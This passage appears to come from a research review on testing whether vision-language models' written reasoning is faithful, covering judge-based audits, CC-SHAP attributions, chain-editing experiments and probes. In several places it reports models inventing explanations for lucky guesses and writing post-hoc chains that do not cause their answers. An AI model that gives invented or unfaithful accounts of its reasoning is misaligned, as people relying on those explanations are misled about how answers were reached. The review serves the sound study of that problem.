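Four separate runs of Claude Opus 5 graded each response that chose the right view, using the images and a record of the real edit. If all four agreed that the explanation was valid, or that it was invented, six more runs reviewed it under stricter instructions. A human reviewer then judged every response, first without the models' verdicts and then with their evidence, and made the final decision. A second person reviewed the explanations that all ten runs had accepted and agreed every time, but this is little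 evidence of how often people would agree on the disputed cases.

The 404 failures include vague explanations as well as invented changes, and they are most common on the kinds of edit where the models did worst. A model that can't detect what changed can still pick the right view by luck and invent a reason. When the results are added up by kind of edit, explanations failed for 102 of the 145 right choices about rotated objects and 31 of the 297 about swapped ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the most accurate model on rotations, at 9.5%, but only 1.2% of its responses to those questions were True solves.

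A coherence check would pass many of these responses. If a model writes that the chair in view B has turned around, the answer "B" follows from that statement even if the chair hasn't turned.

A prompt that produces more valid explanations doesn't always produce more right answers. Cao and colleagues tried different prompts with Astra Pro on 100 selected questions. When given advice on how to compare views, the model made 40 right choices, 23 with valid explanations. When the prompt also required a description of the scene's layout, it made 37 right choices, 29 with valid explanations. These differences are small for 100 questions. Supplying the true camera positions along with the advice had a larger effect, with 61 right choices and 48 valid explanations.

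### Checking chains against annotated photographs

*SpatialChain* (Sousa, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) audited reasoning about real photographs from GQA, an existing dataset. Each photograph in GQA has a scene graph, which lists its objects, their attributes and the spatial relations between them.

Nine models answered 899 questions, nearly all of them yes-or-no. In one question, a knife, a piece of bread and some animals appear from left to right, and the model has to decide whether the animals are kittens (they are birds). The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, received the scene graph, the correct answer and the model's response, but not the photograph. It scored the reasoning from 0 to 1 for "faithfulness", which here means something close to grounding. Sousa and colleagues call a correct answer a "shortcut" if its reasoning scores 0.5 or lower.

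Shortcuts made up 19% to 58% of right answers, depending on the model. InternVL3.5-4B had the highest rate, although its accuracy of 81.3% was tied for the best among models without extra training on the dataset.

These rates depend heavily on whether a score of exactly 0.5 counts as a shortcut. The judge's instructions describe that score as "mostly grounded" with weak or missing support in some step. If only scores of 0.4 or lower count, GLM-4.1-9B's rate falls from 45.3% to 0.3% and GPT-5.4's from 24.6% to zero. InternVL3.5-4B's rate is still 29.6%, so its problems go beyond weak or missing support in some step.

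Sousa and colleagues defend their cutoff by noting that some chains that score 0.5 only repeat the question as a statement, and that people rated these chains low too. In one case, the question is whether a teddy bear is to the right of some hanging bears, and the chain just states that it is. This is true of the image and consistent with the answer, but gives no reason to believe it. The score therefore measures the quality of the argument as well as its truth.

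To validate the judge, six people scored 198 responses, with two people scoring each response. The rank correlation between the judge's faithfulness scores and one person's was 0.49, compared with 0.44 between two people (1 would mean identical rankings). The judge agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another, but people often disagreed. The researchers deliberately included many borderline responses, which probably lowered both correlations.

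In 56 cases, the judge gave a low score and the people gave high ones. The people could see the photograph and often accepted reasoning that mentioned few of the relations in the scene graph. A second judge, GPT-5.6, ranked the models in a similar order but scored much more strictly, which raised Qwen3-VL-8B's shortcut rate from 26% to 59%. The audit is therefore better for comparing models than for estimating how much of one model's reasoning is grounded.

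### Separating observations from inferences

Most photographs have no scene graph. Uppaal and colleagues instead use a strong VLM that looks at the image itself. The judge first describes the image, then splits the chain into steps and labels each one. A perception step reports something in the image, and a reasoning step draws a conclusion from earlier ones. The judge checks only the perception steps:

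$$\text{unfaithful perception rate} = \frac{\text{perception steps that are false of the image}}{\text{all perception steps}}$$

In the stool example, the judge would not check "The second camera stood to the right of the table", because that is an inference rather than a perception step like "the chair is to the right of the table". This is a serious limitation for multi-view questions, since the relations in Xue and colleagues' study were least accurate in the phases that align the frames and answer the question.

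Uppaal and colleagues scored ThinkLite-VL, a reasoning model built from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on three sets of questions about single images:

| Benchmark | Unfaithful perception rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MMVP | 8.4% | 35.0% |
| MMEvalPro (perception questions) | 13.4% | 78.7% |
| HallusionBench | 22.0% | 55.3% |

The model's observations were most accurate on MMVP, where it got the fewest answers right. The benchmarks differ in many ways, but accurate observations evidently don't guarantee accurate answers.

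Two of the researchers annotated 300 chains to validate the judges. Agreement was measured by intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect and the paper treats anything above 0.6 as acceptable. On false perception steps, Claude 4 Sonnet scored 0.69, Qwen2.5-VL-72B 0.66 and LLaVA-NeXT 0.45. However, these scores are based only on the number of false steps in each chain, so a judge could match the human count while flagging the wrong sentences.

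The same study compares self-checking with outside checking. A detector looks for false perception steps, and ThinkLite-VL rewrites any step that the detector flags. These are the results on MMVP, with Claude 4 Sonnet scoring the final chains:

| Detector | Unfaithful perception rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 35.0% |
| ThinkLite-VL itself | 6.5% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 2.1% | 32.0% |
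| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.7% | 39.7% |

Self-checking reduced the rate by about a fifth, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reduced it by about four fifths. Claude may have had an advantage because a related model did the scoring, but Qwen did nearly as well. MMVP has only 300 questions, so the differences in accuracy could easily be noise.

### What an outside reference costs

Self-consistency prompting needs only one more call to the same model. Metadata like Xue and colleagues' is easy to produce for any number of questions, but only if the rooms are computer-generated. For real photographs, people have to annotate the objects and relations. Sousa and colleagues could reuse existing scene graphs, but they note that these contain human errors.

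*Same Space or Not* also used computer-generated scenes, but it still took a lot of human work. The researchers reviewed more than 10,000 candidate questions to get the final 1,000. Grading the explanations then took at least 5,472 model judgments, four for each of the 1,368 responses with the right choice, and a person had to read all of those responses.

Using a strong VLM as the judge is the easiest of these options to set up, and the only one that could check a new photograph without annotation. Kancheti and colleagues used a similar judge to reward grounding during training. But the judge has to be more accurate about the images than the model it is checking. Xue and colleagues' three judges scored only 34.1% to 43.1% on ReMindView-Bench's questions, so they would probably have been poor judges of the later phases without the metadata.

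*MM-CoT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models can verify reasoning about an image without such help. Each question offers four short chains of events, and only one is both true of the photograph and logically sound. On the easier of two image tests, people chose correctly 87.6% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4, the best of 12 models, scored 68.1%, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 58.0%. Newer models would probably do better, but anyone with a model that can reliably check the reasoning could also ask it the original question.

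## Whether the answer depends on the written reasoning

A reasoning chain can describe the images accurately and support the answer, as in the "No slip" response about the armchair, even if it had no influence on that answer.

*When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) describes a benchmark that separates two versions of this problem. In post-hoc reasoning, the steps justify an answer the model had already chosen. In a spurious chain, the steps look coherent but have no causal link to the answer.

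Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish plausible (convincing) explanations from faithful ones. Parcalabescu and Frank (2025), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders Use Images and Text Equally?*, call the two properties "orthogonal", meaning that an explanation can have either without the other. For example, if the model that wrote "Missed turn" really did fail to account for turning around, its argument is unconvincing but faithful, because it accurately records what went wrong.

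To test faithfulness, researchers need more than the finished response. They can measure which parts of the input affected the answer, or change the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

### Comparing the inputs behind an answer and its explanation

Parcalabescu and Frank's measure, CC-SHAP, compares the parts of the input that affected the answer with the parts that affected the explanation. If a model answers "behind" mainly because of the image patch showing the chair, but its explanation depends mainly on the wording of the question, the explanation is probably a poor account of why it chose that answer.

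The measure uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a team's winnings fairly among its players. Here the players are the input tokens (pieces of text and patches of the image), and the winnings are the probability of the model's output. The researchers hide some of the tokens, record the probability, restore one token and record the probability again. With $p$ tokens in total, and $v(S)$ as the probability when only the tokens in set $S$ are visible, the Shapley value of token $j$ is

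$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr).$$

This is the average effect of adding token $j$, over every order in which the tokens could appear. In an invented example with only two parts, a model answers the question about the stool:

| Visible input | Probability of "behind" |
|---|---|
| Neither | 25% |
| Question only | 55% |
| Image only | 35% |
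| Both | 75% |

Adding the question raises the probability by 30 points without the image and by 40 points with it, so its Shapley value is 35 points. Adding the image raises it by 10 points without the question and by 20 points with it, so its Shapley value is 15 points. The two values add up to the whole rise from 25% to 75%.

A real input has far too many combinations to try, so Parcalabescu and Frank sample $2p + 1$ of them. They then calculate the score in three steps:

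1. Divide each value by the sum of the absolute values. In the example, this gives the question a share of 0.7 and the image 0.3. A token that lowered the probability gets a negative share.
2. Do this for every token of the explanation and average the results, which gives each input token one share for the explanation. Treat answers longer than one token in the same way.
3. Compare the answer's shares $a_j$ with the explanation's shares $e_j$:

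$$\text{CC-SHAP} = \frac{\sum_j a_j e_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j e_j^2}}.$$

The score is 1 if the two patterns match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. If the explanation's shares were 0.4 for the question and 0.6 for the image, the score would be 0.84. If the image's share were −0.6 instead, meaning the image lowered the explanation's probability, the score would be 0.18.

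### Low scores and a heavy reliance on text

Parcalabescu and Frank tested four open VLMs from 2023 and 2024, each with 7 billion parameters, on 100 samples per dataset. These are their results for reasoning chains written before the answer. "Photo questions" are open questions from the VQA dataset. In "Spatial captions", the model chooses between a correct caption and one with a wrong spatial relation.

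| Model | CC-SHAP, photo questions | CC-SHAP, spatial captions | Text share for answers, photo questions | Text share for chains, photo questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 0.11 | −0.03 | 87% | 61% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | −0.09 | −0.07 | 97% | 71% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 0.13 | −0.02 | 89% | 83% |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 85% | 83% |

For the three older models, the inputs behind the answer had little in common with those behind the chain. The newest model, mPLUG-Owl3, scored higher, but still far from 1. In all four, the image mattered more for the chain than for the answer. Parcalabescu and Frank ask why a model would barely use the image to answer but then use it to explain the answer.

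The image's share may be smaller in answers than in reasoning partly because a chain names things in the picture, while an answer may be a single letter. A model may also still need the image when the image's share is small. In one test, LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral chose the right caption for all 100 photographs although the image's share in its answers was only 4%, so that 4% presumably determined which caption it chose.

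Parcalabescu and Frank argued in earlier work that faithfulness tests actually measure self-consistency, and they describe CC-SHAP as a self-consistency measure too. It goes deeper than comparing outputs, but they acknowledge that it does not "reach too deeply into a model's internals". A model would score well if it used the same patch of the image for its chain and its answer, even if it didn't use the chain to produce the answer. A chain that did produce the answer could score badly if it first described the whole room, because the average in step 2 would spread its shares over objects that didn't matter. Nobody has a set of explanations known to be faithful, so it is unclear how high a score should be.

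### Editing the chain

A more direct approach is to edit the chain. Many of these tests go back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), in which Lanham and colleagues cut short the chains of text-only models, added mistakes, replaced text with filler or reworded it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a version that replaces the entire chain with three dots and counts the chain as faithful if the answer changes. Rewording, by contrast, should leave the answer the same because it preserves the meaning.

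Lanham and colleagues found that the models' dependence on their written reasoning varied widely between tasks and was only weakly related to how much the reasoning improved accuracy. The models depended on it most for two sets of mathematics and logic questions, perhaps because they couldn't answer those well without it.

Parcalabescu and Frank ran the same edits on three of their VLMs. The results on open questions were useless because nearly every edit changed the wording of the answer, so the models scored 99% or 100% on three of the tests and 0% on rewording. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem, and the table shows how often the chosen option changed, averaged over 11 sets of them. The published score for rewording counts unchanged answers, so the table gives 100% minus that score.

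| Edit to the chain | BakLLaVA | LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut short | 36% | 45% | 51% |
| Replaced with filler | 37% | 43% | 52% |
| Mistake added | 38% | 45% | 57% |
| Reworded, same meaning | 37% | 43% | 52% |

Rewording the chain changed the answer about as often as replacing it with filler. So the changes are weak evidence that these models used the content of their chains, since their answers may have been unstable. Without the rewording condition, BakLLaVA would have appeared to follow its chain on over a third of the questions.

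Newer models do respond to the content of their reasoning. *Seeing Is Not Checking* tested ten VLMs on questions about photographs that each model could already answer, and supplied the first sentence of the reasoning. The models were right 94% of the time on average when that sentence had no factual content, but only 50% of the time when it was a false statement about the image, so most of the errors in the second case came from what the sentence said.

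But the size of the effect depends on how the false statement is worded and where it appears. Adding "Looking at the image" before the statement made all ten models less likely to recover. Moving the statement from the chain of thought to the user's prompt raised Kimi-VL-A3B's recovery rate from 17% to 64% but lowered Gemma-4-26B's from 84% to 37%.

The study also compares the answer each chain reached with the final answer. The chain reached the false answer in 2,914 cases, but the final answer was still correct in 742 of them. A coherence check should detect these mismatches. It would be less likely to detect a problem when the model never mentioned the false sentence and used the true fact instead, which happened in more than half of the recoveries the researchers examined. A reader could not tell from the conclusion that the model had ignored the opening sentence.

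### Why different edits can disagree

These tests can give conflicting results for the same response, because an answer may have more than one source of support. Suppose the images alone are enough for a model to answer that the stool is behind the table, and its chain also concludes with "behind". Deleting the chain leaves the answer unchanged, which suggests that the chain didn't matter. Replacing it with a persuasive argument for "front" might change the answer, which would suggest that it did. Both results are right, because deletion tests whether the model needed the chain, while replacement tests whether a different chain could change the answer.

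Repetition inside a chain causes a similar problem. *Be Faithful When Response* (2026) removes one unit of reasoning at a time from a chain that led to a correct answer and counts how many removals make the answer wrong. If the chain states twice that the second camera was to the right of the table, removing either statement may have no effect, even if the answer depends on having at least one of them.

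Some VLMs zoom in on part of a picture and add the crop to their reasoning. In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) separately edited the text and the crops in the reasoning of two such models, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner. Adding mistakes to the text lowered average accuracy by 3 to 13 points, depending on the model and benchmark. Replacing the crops with the wrong parts of the image changed average accuracy by less than two points.

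Liu and colleagues conclude that the models largely ignore the visual evidence in their chains, but the full image was still available, so replacing a crop didn't remove the information. Many crops also held little useful information. On V* Bench, a test of finding small details, GPT-4o answered correctly from the crops alone in only 59% of cases for DeepEyes and 41% for Pixel-Reasoner. When Liu and colleagues trained a model to choose more useful crops, the figure rose to 76%, and replacing the crops then lowered the model's score by 3.7 points. Mistakes in the text lowered its score by 17.8 points, so it still relied much more on its text than on the crops.

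### When the answer becomes available

Cutting a chain of reasoning at several points can show when the model has enough to answer. Xu, Tiwari and Zhang (2026) did this with two Qwen3.5 and two Gemma 4 models in *From Perception to Integration*. Each image had a dividing line with 8 to 12 partly hidden red and blue shapes on each side, and the question was which side had more red circles. The images came in pairs with the same shapes in the same positions, but the colors rearranged so that the correct side switched.

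The models could usually make the separate judgments the task requires, such as matching a color to a shape, without writing any reasoning, but combining them was harder. When they answered directly, they got 58.6% of the images right on average, compared with 50% for guessing, and got both images right in only 21.0% of pairs. When they wrote out their reasoning, they got 75.5% of the images right and both images right in 61.8% of pairs.

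Xu and colleagues then cut the reasoning at five points: before it began, one third and two thirds of the way through, at its last token, and just before the final choice. At each point they added a fixed phrase to prompt an answer and compared the model's scores for "left" and "right". They also trained a linear readout to predict the correct side from the model's internal state.

Neither method was consistently accurate before the reasoning began. Both improved as the reasoning went on, and by its last token both were highly accurate for all four models. The correct answer was often available well before the last token, though it came later for the smaller Gemma model than for the other three.

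On this task, the models don't seem to have had a reliable answer from the start and written the reasoning to fit it. By contrast, Cox and colleagues could often predict small text models' answers before the models wrote their first word. But the experiment has no filler condition, so it can't show whether the models needed the content of their reasoning or just the extra computation from writing more tokens. It also leaves out pairs where either response failed to reach an answer, which may make the reasoning look more reliable than it was.

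Xu and colleagues also built a detector that stops the reasoning when an answer seems ready, and tested it on ordinary benchmarks. On MMStar, a general set of visual questions, it cut Qwen3.5-4B's reasoning from an average of 2,041 tokens to 255. Accuracy barely changed because two opposite effects nearly cancelled out. Stopping early gained 96 correct answers on questions where the full reasoning never finished, but lost 95 on the 1,233 questions where it did. So the later reasoning determined whether the answer was right on at least 95 of those 1,233 questions, or about 8%.

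Even when an answer is available early, later reasoning can still affect it. A model might have the right answer after 256 tokens, then use the remaining tokens to check it or change it to a wrong one. Xu and colleagues measure when an answer is available and don't present this as a test of faithfulness.

### When the chain and the image support different answers

The final answer can also depend too much on the chain of reasoning. In *The Image Still Has a Say*, Pan, Xu and Shen (2026) studied multiple-choice questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B got wrong after writing a chain. They scored the options after 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the chain. In 33.8% of the errors, the wrong option had taken the lead by the halfway point and kept it to the end.

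The early leads were small. At the start, the correct option averaged 28.5% and the wrong one 26.8%. A quarter of the way through the chain, the wrong option led 28.5% to 26.6%.

To measure how much the image still supported each option, Pan and colleagues kept the chain fixed and replaced the image with a blank, blurred or unrelated one. An option's "visual lift" is its probability with the real image minus its average probability with the three replacements. Over the course of the chain, the lift for the correct option rose from 3.6 to 7.4 points, while the lift for the wrong option fell from 2.6 to 1.5. The wrong option still ended up more probable because the text gave it a larger advantage than the image gave the correct one.

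Pan and colleagues then tried to correct the answer without changing the written reasoning, by rerunning only the answer line. Their method shifts some of the model's attention from the chosen option and the last part of the reasoning to the image patches most relevant to the question. Accuracy rose in all 30 combinations of six models and five benchmarks, by an average of 2.6 points. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the method corrected 7% to 18% of the wrong answers, depending on the benchmark, and made 1% to 3% of the right ones wrong.

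Control conditions make this more convincing. On one set of multiple-choice questions, the full method gained 3.2 points, while asking for the answer again and moving attention to random patches each gained only 0.4. Taking attention only from the last part of the reasoning gained 1.2 points, so the chain seems to account for only part of the effect. The wording of the chosen option, in the prompt and the chain, also matters. The method can't help when the image doesn't support the right answer. Pan and colleagues describe their measurements of visual support as correlational.

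A repaired answer may no longer match its reasoning chain. In one example, a plant is to the left of some bricks, but the question asks about the scene from the viewpoint of a person sitting in it. The chain repeats "left", and the model chooses "front-left". The repair changes the answer to the correct option but leaves the chain unchanged. Self-consistency prompting could well pass the original response and fail the repaired one.

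### Probes, entropy and attention

Xue and colleagues also trained a small neural network, called a probe, to predict a model's scores for the final answer from its scores for possible next tokens at the end of each reasoning phase. The probe's error rose from one phase to the next and was higher for larger models. They interpret this as a progressive loss of information relevant to the task.

A rising loss doesn't establish that the model is losing information about the room. The probe predicts the model's own answer, right or wrong, so its loss doesn't directly measure that information. The scores at the end of a phase are also for the next token, which may just be the next phase's heading, so they could become less useful for predicting the answer even if the model's internal state still contained everything it needed. Xu and colleagues used internal states to predict the correct answer,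 and found that this became easier as reasoning went on.

The comparison between model sizes has another problem. The loss is a cross-entropy, which has two parts:

$$H(p, q) = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q).$$

Here $p$ is the model's distribution over answers and $q$ is the probe's prediction. $H(p)$ measures how spread out the model's answer probabilities are, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the probe's prediction is from them. A model with more spread-out probabilities produces a higher loss even if the probe is perfect. Xue and colleagues call the analysis "linear probing", but their probe is a four-layer network, so the loss also depends on how well that network was trained.

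The lower entropy of chains that led to correct answers is easier to interpret. It appeared at every model size and was clearest in the larger models. High entropy may therefore be a useful warning of a wrong answer, though the results appear only as plots, with no measure of how well entropy predicts errors. Entropy also doesn't show whether the answer depended on the chain, because a model could be equally confident while working out an answer and while justifying one it already had.

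Attention maps, which show where in the image a model's processing concentrates, can mislead in a similar way. In *SPD-Faith Bench*, Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked VLMs to find differences between two nearly identical photographs. In some cases the model attended to the right region but described it wrongly, which Lv and colleagues take as evidence of post-hoc rationalization. But a model can also misread the color of an object it attends to. In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, models that accepted a false statement about an object still attended to that object more than to the rest of the image.
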